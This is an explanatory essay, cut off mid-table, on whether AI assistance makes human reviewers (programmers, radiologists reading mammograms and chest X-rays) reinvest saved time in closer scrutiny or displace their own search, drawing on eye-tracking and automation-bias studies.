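# Does AI assistance change where human reviewers spend their thinking time?

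## What saved time means and where it can go

Many people work as reviewers, judging whether a piece of work contains an error or breaks a rule. Radiologists read scans for signs of disease, programmers read one another's code before it goes into a product, content moderators judge whether posts break a platform's rules, and court staff go through case files. A newer group of reviewers rates the answers that AI systems give.

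Reviewers increasingly work with AI assistance, meaning anything an AI system shows them before they decide, such as a mark on a scan, a comment on a line of code, a recommended decision or a quoted source. This may save time, and what reviewers do with that time affects how many errors they miss. A radiologist who no longer has to search for suspicious spots could examine the difficult ones more closely, or could just spend less time examining scans.

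### The steps of a review

Suppose a programmer has to review a colleague's change to the code that issues refunds in an online shop. The change arrives as a pull request, a bundle of edited code with a description of its purpose. The reviewer finds the edited files, the older code that depends on them, and the tests. She reads them, then reasons about questions such as what happens when a customer returns half an order twice. Finally, she decides whether to approve the change and writes comments for her colleague. In practice, reviewers move back and forth between these steps. AI affects some of the steps more than others.

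Review activities also take different amounts of time. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners to rank eight of them from the most time (rank 1) to the least (rank 8). For code by human authors, understanding the purpose of the change had a mean rank of 2.98 and reasoning about non-trivial logic 3.18, compared with 5.25 for writing feedback and 5.98 for running the code. Based on these self-reports, a tool that drafts feedback shortens a fairly small step, while one that explains the change or analyzes its logic affects steps that take more time.

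The kind of help matters too. Evidence, such as a list of every place that calls the refund function, reduces the time reviewers spend searching but leaves the decision to them. A verdict, such as "safe to approve", can also replace their reasoning and their decision.

AI also adds work, because the reviewer has to read its output and check whether it is right, which can take a long time. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, evaluation stays slow even when the AI's contribution proves sound, because someone may still have to read the original sources or reproduce a result. The length of the output is a poor guide to the time needed, which also depends on novelty, the available evidence, the checker's expertise and the stakes.

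Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied how AI changed the way developers spent their time when writing code rather than reviewing it. They randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers, and labelled a sample of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output (4% of their time) and reviewing or cleaning up that output (9%). Overall, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

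The tools in that trial were mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, started a new experiment in August 2025 but judged its data unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup smaller than the true one. The finding about added activities is more robust than the percentage, because any tool that produces output creates something for people to check.

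### Where the time can go

Suppose the AI takes ten minutes off the refund review. Reinvestment means spending those minutes on the same change, for example by tracing one more odd case through the code. The reviewer can also test the AI's comments, move on to the next pull request in the queue, or finish early. Most days probably include a mix of these.

Survey evidence from other kinds of work suggests that finishing early is the less common choice. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 Danish occupations in late 2023 and 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the workers put more than 80% of the time they saved into other work tasks, including new ones that AI had created, such as editing AI-written text. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. These figures are self-reported and not specific to reviewers.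 If reviewers behave like the Danish sample, they spend much of the time they save on other tasks rather than reinvesting it in the review.

Checking the AI can take a lot of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI grading system on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Participants often went through every test one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Checking all 82 answers in that time would leave about 15 seconds for each.

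If the saved time goes to more cases, reviewers spend less time on each one and may feel hurried. The evidence is mixed on whether hurrying makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites some experiments in which time limits increased reliance and others in which they reduced it.

AI assistance may also save no time to reallocate. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in real clinical workflows. Of the 33 that measured time, 67% reported reductions, but three meta-analyses covering 12 studies found no significant effect. This doesn't prove that AI saves no time, but AI most often served as a second reader in these clinics, which adds output to look at without necessarily removing a step.

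### Two hypotheses

According to the reinvestment hypothesis, when AI shortens one part of a review, reviewers spend at least some of the saved time examining the same work more closely. In the refund example, the programmer would read more of the surrounding code or reason through more cases. The hypothesis is false if AI saves time but the reviewer spends no more time on any part of their own examination.

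According to the displacement hypothesis, AI assistance replaces part of the reviewer's own search or reasoning, and the reviewer does no other thinking instead. Assisted reviewers would then examine less of the material that the AI left unmarked, and find fewer of the errors in it, than unaided reviewers do. If they match unaided reviewers on both measures, the AI has not displaced their search. The hypothesis fails entirely if their reasoning about the marked material also remains sound when the AI is wrong.

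A reviewer may examine a change exactly as before, save ten minutes on the write-up and move on to the next one, in which case AI assistance neither reduces nor deepens their scrutiny. It can also do both in a single review, as when someone skips the files without AI comments and examines the rest more closely. Where AI does displace a person's scrutiny, the result need not be harmful. Fewer errors may get through if the AI searches better than the person did.

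The harm comes when a reviewer follows the AI on an item that the AI got wrong and the reviewer would have got right alone. This is called over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds broad agreement across disciplines that over-reliance is typically unintentional, grows out of misplaced trust or expectations, and produces measurable failures of judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measure it by checking whether people err more often with the AI's help than without it on the items the AI got wrong. They call it under-reliance when a person errs although the AI was right.

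Automation bias is behind much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People with this bias act on the system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* sets out one established way to measure the bias, which is to count the correct first judgements that people abandon after seeing wrong output. This method isolates the AI's influence well, but it needs a judgement on record before the output appears, so it is a poor fit for problems that nobody went looking for.

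The two hypotheses also matter for scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided, usually with help from other AI. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also refer to overseeing a large number of outputs. Most of these methods break a hard judgement into smaller ones and, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes, assume that a person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Reinvestment would help make that assumption true, because the AI would free the person's attention for the difficult pieces. Under displacement, the person's approval would partly repeat the AI's conclusions. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols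 in production, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments and ordinary reviewing jobs.

### What each measure can show

Total time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the invented figures below, two programmers each review the refund change six minutes faster with AI than without it.

| Minutes spent on | Without AI | Reviewer A, with AI | Reviewer B, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
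| Finding material | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading it | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| Deciding | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Writing up | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Checking the AI's output | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 34 |

Reviewer A let the AI fetch files and draft comments, and reinvested four of the saved minutes in reasoning. Reviewer B stopped reading the files that had no AI comments, which is displacement. Timing the reviews does not show which of the two happened.

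Differences in reading time between cases can also mislead. In German breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a median reading time of 16 seconds for scans that AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for scans it had left unclassified. The tag may have made radiologists faster, or AI may have tagged scans that would have been quick to read without it. Reading times from the group without AI could have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers could not measure them.

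Longer review times are also hard to interpret. Reviewers may spend some of the extra minutes waiting for the AI or working through its output, and people also slow down when a choice is close. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) had 25 people make 70 choices each about dividing money. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, which could suggest that generosity requires deliberation. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option. In another game, they could reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and generosity by changing how much generosity cost. A reviewer whose first impression clashes with an AI verdict may likewise take longer because an easy case has become a close one.

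Taking longer doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on three puzzles that invite a wrong intuitive answer and found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy.

We could distinguish reviewer A from reviewer B by observing how long each spends on each step. Their memories would be a poor substitute, since the developers whom Becker and colleagues studied mistakenly believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. Rahman and colleagues found that when reviewers thought an AI had written the code, running it rose from a mean rank of 5.98 to 4.91. But one activity can rise in a ranking only if another falls, even if reviewers spend more minutes on everything. Even a recording of ten minutes of reading does not show whether the reviewer read closely or skimmed.

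Eye tracking is a closer measure of attention. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* summarises early work on chest X-rays, in which Kundel and Nodine sorted missed lung nodules by where radiologists had looked. They classed about 30% of the misses as search errors, because the gaze never landed near the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors, where the gaze rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, and about 45% were decision errors, where it rested there longer. Most misses therefore happened in places where the radiologist had looked. The boundary between recognition and decision errors is rough because different abnormalities take different times to recognise, as *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out.

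Reviewers can also look at something for a long time and still miss it. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, reports an average gaze of 3.10 seconds on nodules that radiologists looked at but missed. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan. More than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Gaze data are therefore better evidence of displacement than of reinvestment, because a region that nobody looked at almost certainly got no close scrutiny, but a long look doesn't guarantee close scrutiny.

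Coverage, the share of the material that a reviewer looks at or comments on, is lopsided in the same way. It also depends on what the researcher counts. A programmer who reads a file closely and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, so measuring coverage by comments understates how much careful reviewers read.

The measure closest to the purpose of reviewing is the number of escaped errors, those still present when the review ends. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as effective when it makes harms rarer and less severe. Counting escaped errors requires an independent audit. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) distinguishes clock time from time net of later errors, and wants the audit to be blind and to cover both assisted and unassisted work. If fewer errors escape, even a good audit doesn't show why. The reviewers may have looked harder, or the AI may have caught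 more while they looked less.

Errors the AI did not flag are more informative, because reviewers have to find them on their own. Researchers need material with known errors, an AI that misses some of them, and a comparison group that reviews the same material without help. If the assisted group finds fewer of the unflagged errors, that is evidence for displacement and against reinvestment. Gaze or coverage data can then show whether reviewers never looked at the errors or looked and saw nothing wrong. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes this kind of loss in mammography, where computer-aided detection helps readers find cancers when it is accurate, but when it fails, they miss more cancers and raise more false alarms.

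## Mammography: where radiologists look when AI marks suspicious areas

In breast screening, a radiologist examines X-rays of a woman who has no symptoms, usually two of each breast, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Screening helps separate reinvestment from displacement because a camera can record where the radiologist looks on the images, and later tests show which women had cancer.

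The most detailed evidence comes from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists who read the same 150 examinations with and without AI. Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), adds figures for each radiologist and a follow-up experiment.

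### How the researchers recorded attention

The radiologists had between 4 and 32 years of screening experience and typically read about 11,000 examinations a year. Half of the 150 test examinations came from women with cancer. Each radiologist read the whole set unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara 2.1.0, a commercial AI system. Transpara scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100, and the highest score determines the examination's risk category: low, intermediate, medium-high or very high. Radiologists saw this category, which is close to a verdict, as soon as they opened a case. They had to click a button to see the marks, which mainly show where to look on the images.

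The eye tracker was a small camera with two infrared lights in front of the screen, according to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*. It recorded the point of gaze 60 times a second. The researchers used these points to identify fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. They drew a circle around each fixation with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle, or about 2.6 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Coverage was the share of the breast inside the circles. For the cancers, they also measured how long the gaze stayed on the lesion or within 3 degrees of its edge.

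Coverage was only 11.1% even without AI, partly because the monitor was large and showed both breasts in both views. Radiologists could still notice some things in the other 89% with their peripheral vision, but a drop in coverage means they looked directly at less of the breast.

### The same total, spent differently

| Average | Without AI | With AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
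| Reading time per examination | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at lesions | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time until the first look at a lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers recalled) | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |

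The AUC is the chance that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen examination with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC can improve even if few recall decisions change, because radiologists also rated their suspicion on a sliding scale.

Average reading time barely changed when radiologists used AI, but their attention shifted toward the lesions. They spent about a second longer on the lesions and looked directly at roughly a seventh less of the breast.

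The radiologists also shifted reading time between examinations. With AI, the average time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds for examinations that the AI rated low risk, and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds for those it rated medium-high. In total, each radiologist saved about four minutes on the 47 low-risk examinations and spent nearly three extra minutes on the 16 medium-high ones. Coverage was averaged over all 150 examinations, so some of the decrease probably comes from the quicker readings of low-risk cases.

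This resembles reinvestment, with radiologists shifting time from easy cases to harder ones. But some of the extra time must be time spent checking the AI's marks. When the AI marks a real lesion, checking the mark also means examining the lesion, so eye tracking cannot separate the two.

### Better aim or less search

Gommers and colleagues interpret the change as a more efficient search. With AI, radiologists missed cancers in 115 of 900 readings, compared with 165 without it. Experienced radiologists also tend to look at less of an image than beginners and still do better, so low coverage can be a sign of skill.

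The types of misses lend this view some support. The researchers sorted them as Kundel and Nodine had for lung nodules, but drew the line between recognition and decision errors at one second. Their percentages imply about 21 search errors, 50 recognition errors and 94 decision errors without AI, and 10, 24 and 81 with it. Search errors should have risen if looking at less of the breast had made radiologists overlook cancers, but they did not. This is only weak evidence, because the shares of the three types did not differ significantly with and without AI.

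The other interpretation is that radiologists searched the unmarked tissue less, but this barely affected how many cancers they found because the AI overlooked so few. It rated none of the 75 cancers low risk and put 71 of them in the top two categories.

The AI gave only an intermediate rating to the remaining four cancers, and the radiologists did slightly worse on these with its help, recalling the women in 19 of 48 readings, compared with 22 without it. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled a 50-year-old woman with an ill-defined mass when reading alone, but only four did with AI. That fits the pattern of over-reliance, though four cancers are far too few to estimate how often it happens.

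The individual results are also inconclusive. Four radiologists recalled fewer of the cancers with AI and also covered less of the breast. But their specificity rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone rather than worse at finding cancers. The radiologist whose sensitivity improved most, from 65% to 84%, covered slightly more of the breast with AI.

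The order of events within a reading is more informative. Radiologists' eyes reached the lesion no sooner with AI, and their gaze covered 7.5% of the breast before they switched the marks on and 4.7% afterwards. The researchers infer that radiologists began with their usual search and then concentrated on the marked regions. This is plausible, but the search would narrow somewhat even without the marks, because radiologists who have just looked over an image have less left to inspect.

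AI marks can widen the search rather than narrow it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, found that radiologists who saw boxes around suspicious areas took longer and looked at more of the lungs, although they also found the lesions sooner. The effect probably depends on the type of image and on how the software presents its findings.

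The Radboud results on coverage therefore fit the displacement hypothesis, but the study barely tests whether radiologists find fewer of the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

### What a test set full of cancers changes

Half of the test examinations came from women with cancer, whereas the Dutch screening programme detected cancer in 0.72% of the women it screened in 2024. An AI warning was therefore more likely to indicate cancer in the test than it would be in screening. Both reading conditions used the same examinations, so the high share of cancers does not by itself favour either one.

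In the test set, the AI rated 103 examinations above low risk, and 75 of them, nearly three in four, came from women with cancer. If it rated healthy women in ordinary screening as it did here, where 28 of 75 were rated above low risk, only about one in fifty such ratings would point to a cancer. Radiologists who met that many false warnings might pay less attention to the marks, so the AI could do less to improve their aim and narrow their search. They would also find the low-risk label almost always right, which could make them search those examinations even less. The Radboud data can't show which effect would be stronger.

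In an editorial published with the paper, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, noted that people miss more targets when targets are rare (Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). He wondered whether the radiologists had behaved as though cancer were much more common than it is in practice. They knew the set contained extra cancers, but not how many.

Low-risk examinations, which radiologists read faster with AI, are far more common in real screening than in this test. Gommers and colleagues therefore expect that AI might reduce total reading time in practice, but did not test this.

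Another weakness is that all the radiologists read the mammograms unaided first, because the researchers reused readings from an earlier experiment. Anything they remembered about the images would have favored the AI condition. However, they never learned the diagnoses, and they are unlikely to have remembered much about 150 mammograms after seven weeks.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Testing displacement properly requires cancers that the AI missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham deliberately included such cancers in *Automation bias in action* (2026). They asked ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to assess 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with Lunit's AI software. The software marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

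The AI marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It put false marks on 14 examinations of women without cancer and correctly left six normal examinations unmarked. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with AI.

This is the source of the "32%" in reports of the full paper, which *Radiology* published in July 2026. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes unassisted readers as having a 32 percent higher sensitivity, but the gap is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, the ten readers found about 80% more of these cancers alone than with AI. Both figures cover only the 14 cancers that the AI missed, so they do not measure how AI affected sensitivity across all 40 cancers in the set.

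In ordinary screening, AI misses a much smaller share of cancers than 14 in 40. In a UCLA-led study described in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), AI would have caught 94% of cancers on standard mammograms if every intermediate or elevated rating counted as positive. If radiologists lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the other 6%, they would miss about another 2% of all cancers. By comparison, the Radboud radiologists recalled 6 percentage points more of the cancers that the AI rated very high risk. These numbers come from different studies and give only a rough idea of scale, but they suggest that AI could help overall and still make radiologists considerably worse on the cancers it misses.

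False marks did less damage. On the 14 examinations that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so they made fewer unnecessary recalls. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 by the software. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read alone, and two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers can also examine a marked area and reject the mark, but nothing prompts them to look again at an area the AI failed to mark.

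Checking the marks took time. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Like the German reading times, these figures compare different mammograms, so checking cannot account for the whole nine-second difference.

The order of the readings could also explain the main result. As at Radboud, everyone read unaided first. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found. Such a general change would also have reduced sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, so those cases can be used to test this explanation.

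### Whether less looking explains the misses

Reduced coverage could lead to a missed cancer. A radiologist who sees no AI warning on a case may expect a normal result, make a shorter search and never look near a faint mass in the outer part of the breast. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, believes that this happened in the Nottingham study. He writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" and that the visual search contracted.

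The gaze measurements are much weaker than that. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Fixations were also slightly shorter in some cases, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie attributes this second change to the missed cancers, and Pesapane seems to as well. But the researchers attribute it to the examinations with false marks, both in their abstract and in a comment, quoted by Hall, about a "more superficial review" of false alarms.

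The number of fixations per second also does not show which parts of the breast the readers skipped, or whether they ever looked at the cancer. A reader could make fewer fixations and still inspect every suspicious area.

A simple calculation suggests that reduced coverage would explain only part of the loss. To recall a woman because of a lesion, a radiologist has to look at it and then judge it suspicious enough:

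P(recall) = P(look) × P(recall, given a look)

The readers recalled 71% of these cancers when they worked alone. If AI made them 14% less likely to look at a lesion, in line with the fall in coverage at Radboud, but did not affect their judgement, they would recall 0.71 × 0.86, or about 61%. That explains 10 points of the 32-point drop. The other 22 would have to come from lesions that readers looked at and dismissed.

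The 14% could be too high, because radiologists who search less probably skip the least suspicious tissue first, or too low, because they may cut their search further when the AI marks nothing. But the Radboud misses are consistent with the calculation, since even without AI, radiologists had looked at 87% of the cancers they failed to recall.

AI can also influence how radiologists judge what they see. A radiologist may notice a faint mass, see that the AI has not marked it, and conclude that it is harmless. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7%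 to 19.8%. The suggestion applied to the whole mammogram, so readers could choose the wrong category even if they examined all the tissue. These figures compare right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how well the readers would have done alone.

The Nottingham study is fairly good evidence that readers find fewer cancers when the AI misses them, but it cannot show that this happens because they search less of the breast. To test that, researchers would need to check whether each reader's gaze reached each missed lesion, with and without AI, and vary the order of the two conditions. Reduced coverage would be the likely cause if the extra misses were mostly search errors, but if they were mostly decision errors, telling radiologists to search the whole breast would do little good.

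### When to show the marks

If seeing AI output early influences where radiologists look, showing it later might protect their own judgement. The Radboud team thought their design already did this to some extent, since radiologists had to ask for the marks. They tested the idea in a follow-up experiment, reported in Gommers's thesis.

Nine radiologists read 150 new examinations three times, at least 18 days apart. They read them once without AI, once with the risk category shown on opening and the marks available on request, and once with everything visible immediately. This time the order of the conditions varied at random between radiologists. Half of the examinations came from women with cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many on which the AI did badly. They counted 48 as AI mistakes, either examinations with cancer that the AI scored below 43 out of 100 or examinations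 without cancer that it scored 43 or more.

| AUC | No AI | Marks on request | Marks shown immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (102 examinations) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AI wrong (48 examinations) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All examinations | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

Radiologists did better with AI when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and both effects were statistically significant. Making them ask for the marks did not help noticeably. Some values are below 0.5 because these 48 examinations combine cancers that look harmless with healthy tissue that looks suspicious, and such images mislead both people and software.

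Because the order was random, this experiment is better evidence of over-reliance than the Nottingham study, but it provides less evidence about missed cancers in particular. The reported percentages imply that the AI gave low scores to only nine cancers, so there were 81 readings of them in each condition. Radiologists recalled the woman in 22 of those readings without AI, in 16 with marks on request and in 10 with marks shown immediately. Delaying the marks might help a little, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

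The experiment also delayed only part of the AI's output. In both AI conditions, radiologists saw the risk category as soon as they opened the case, so they knew the AI's assessment before examining the mammograms. Hiding the category as well might work better, and three of the nine radiologists said they would have preferred this. Screening in the Capital Region of Denmark partly follows this approach by instructing radiologists to consider the AI's marks only after their own evaluation.

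AI saved no time here either. Reading time averaged 32 seconds without AI and 35 seconds in both AI conditions, which was not a significant difference. All nine radiologists still wanted to use AI.

### Leaving out whole examinations

Wolfe argued in his editorial that marking suspicious areas does not save a large amount of time. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, he suggested using AI for triage, so that radiologists could skip perhaps a quarter or a third of screening cases.

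In the Radboud experiment, an unaided radiologist would take 49 minutes to read 100 examinations, at 29.4 seconds each. Reading them with AI marks took about two minutes longer, although that difference could be chance. Using AI to remove a third of the examinations would instead save around 14 minutes, assuming that these were low-risk cases, which took 25.1 seconds each without AI.

Wolfe also pointed out that the AI did better alone (AUC 0.99) than the radiologists did with its help (0.97). He calculated that the AI could have identified half of the examinations without cancer as normal and still caught every cancer. On this test set, the radiologists would have made fewer mistakes if they had trusted the AI more.

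Triage displaces search by design, since nobody searches the examinations that the AI removes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many cancers those examinations contain, and 75 cancers are too few to tell. An AI that missed none of 75 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The Dutch programme found 6,303 cancers in 2024, and 4% of those would be about 250. Wolfe also chose his cut-off when the results were already known, which makes the cut-off appear to perform better than it would on new cases.

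*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates the effect of letting AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram in Norway. This would halve the work of reading screening images but have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload at breast centres, because reading those images is a small part of their job.

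## Chest X-ray reports drafted by AI

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram mainly has to decide whether to recall the woman. A chest X-ray also requires a written report on the heart and lungs, which AI can now draft. The draft could save time in two ways. The radiologist may examine the X-ray as carefully as before and just type less. Or she may read the draft and then only glance at the X-ray, which saves search time but may lead her to miss errors in the draft. An eye tracker can distinguish these two cases, as long as the X-ray and the report occupy different parts of the screen.

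Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues set up a screen like this at University Hospital Aachen in Germany, with the X-ray on the right and the report on the left. Their paper, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), appeared in the journal *Radiology* in 2026.

### Three ways to report the same X-rays

Eight readers reported on 35 bedside chest X-rays from intensive care, most of them normal or mildly abnormal. Four were novices, two of them medical students and two residents who had not finished their training in radiography. The novices had reported 75 chest X-rays on average, and at least one had never reported any. The other four were residents who had finished that training and had reported about 4,500 each. None of these four was board-certified yet, so they were experienced only compared with the novices.

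Each reader reviewed the same X-rays in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. In the first, they typed a report in their own words, with keyboard shortcuts for common phrases. In the second, they used a structured form, picking a grade from a drop-down list for each of five kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Every entry defaulted to "none" or "normal". In the third, AI had already filled in the same form, and readers could accept or change its grades. This AI was a conventional image classifier trained on the hospital's X-rays, not a language model. The researchers warned readers that it was a work in progress and might make mistakes.

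### Where the saved seconds went

The first three rows below are averages from the study. The last two follow from them by simple arithmetic.

| Per X-ray, all eight readers | Free text | Structured form | Form pre-filled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting time | 88.1 s | 37.3 s | 25.0 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 25.1 s | 16.5 s | 10.6 s |
| Time looking at the report | 16.9 s | 6.0 s | 4.6 s |
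| Remaining time | 46.1 s | 14.8 s | 9.8 s |
| X-ray's share of the time spent looking at either | 60% | 73% | 70% |

The pre-filled form saved 63 seconds per X-ray compared with free text. Readers spent 14.5 fewer seconds looking at the X-ray and 12.3 fewer looking at the report. The other 36 seconds came from time when the eye tracker recorded their gaze on neither. Much of that time was probably spent typing with their eyes on the keyboard, because it fell by two thirds once readers had a form to click through. It also includes pauses between X-rays and moments when the tracker lost the reader's eyes.

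These gaps in the recording are too short for readers to have spent the saved time looking at the X-ray. Even if they had looked at it for all of the remaining 9.8 seconds in the AI session, their total would have been 20.4 seconds, still less than the 25.1 seconds recorded with free text. On average, then, readers finished sooner and did not spend the saved time on other parts of the task.

Time on the report fell even more steeply than time on the X-ray, so the X-ray's share rose from 60% to 70%. Radiology Business' *Combining structured reporting with AI drastically reduces turnaround times* quotes the published paper's conclusion that structured reporting improved efficiency "by directing visual attention toward the image". That fairly describes the proportions, but readers spent less than half as long looking at the X-ray with the pre-filled form as with free text.

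With the form and the pre-filled form, readers seem to have searched the X-ray at the same pace as with free text but stopped sooner. They made about three fixations per second on the X-ray in every mode. Saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes between fixations, fell from 205 per X-ray with free text to 123 with the form and 97 with the pre-filled form. On the report, they fell from 100 to 53 and 54, respectively.

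Most research on AI drafts records only total time, so it doesn't show whether drafts change where radiologists spend their thinking time. *genai boosts radiology reporting efficiency* compares 23,960 X-rays at a hospital where radiologists took 160 seconds to document an X-ray with an AI draft and 189 without one. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert radiologists finalised reports faster when they had the AI's written reasoning, especially for abnormal X-rays. Abnormal X-rays take more writing and more searching, so the extra time saved on them may come from either or both.

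### What the form did and what the AI did

The structured form, which involved no AI, accounts for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. Part of that saving depends on radiologists typing their chest X-ray reports, as they do in Aachen. In many other hospitals they dictate reports and can keep their eyes on the image while they speak. Khoobi and colleagues mention an earlier pilot study of brain scans in which readers dictated their free-text reports. Using a template instead slowed them down and drew their gaze away from the images.

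Readers using either version of the form also looked more at the central and lower parts of the lungs, where the listed findings appear, and less at the tops of the lungs and structures outside the heart and lungs. Even a checklist without AI can therefore narrow a search, much as AI marks narrowed radiologists' coverage of mammograms. The form had no field for a collapsed lung or a broken rib, and the study did not score such findings, so it could not detect any harm from the narrower search.

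Filling in the form with AI saved another 12 seconds. About half of that, six seconds, was time spent looking at the X-ray, one second was time spent looking at the report, and five came from the remaining time. This split is uncertain because only the fall in total time was statistically significant, and none of the differences in gaze between the two versions of the form were. With only eight readers and a strict threshold, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

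The AI improved accuracy much more than the form did. The researchers compared each report with the majority vote of six expert radiologists, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They used a version that penalises large disagreements about severity more than small ones. Kappa was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the form and 0.71 with the form pre-filled by the AI.

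Most of this last improvement came from fewer false alarms. Across all readers and X-rays, false alarms (findings reported where the experts saw none) fell from 451 with the empty form to 311 with the pre-filled one, while missed findings fell from 107 to 89. Readers may have spent less time on the X-ray partly because seeing the AI's "none" settled doubts they would otherwise have pursued.

### Novices and experienced readers

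The averages hide a large difference between the two groups.

| Per X-ray | Novices, form | Novices, pre-filled | Experienced, form | Experienced, pre-filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting time | 51.0 s | 31.1 s | 23.6 s | 18.8 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 25.5 s | 12.9 s | 7.5 s | 8.3 s |
| Time looking at the report | 7.5 s | 4.0 s | 4.5 s | 5.2 s |
| Remaining time | 18.0 s | 14.2 s | 11.6 s | 5.3 s |
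| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

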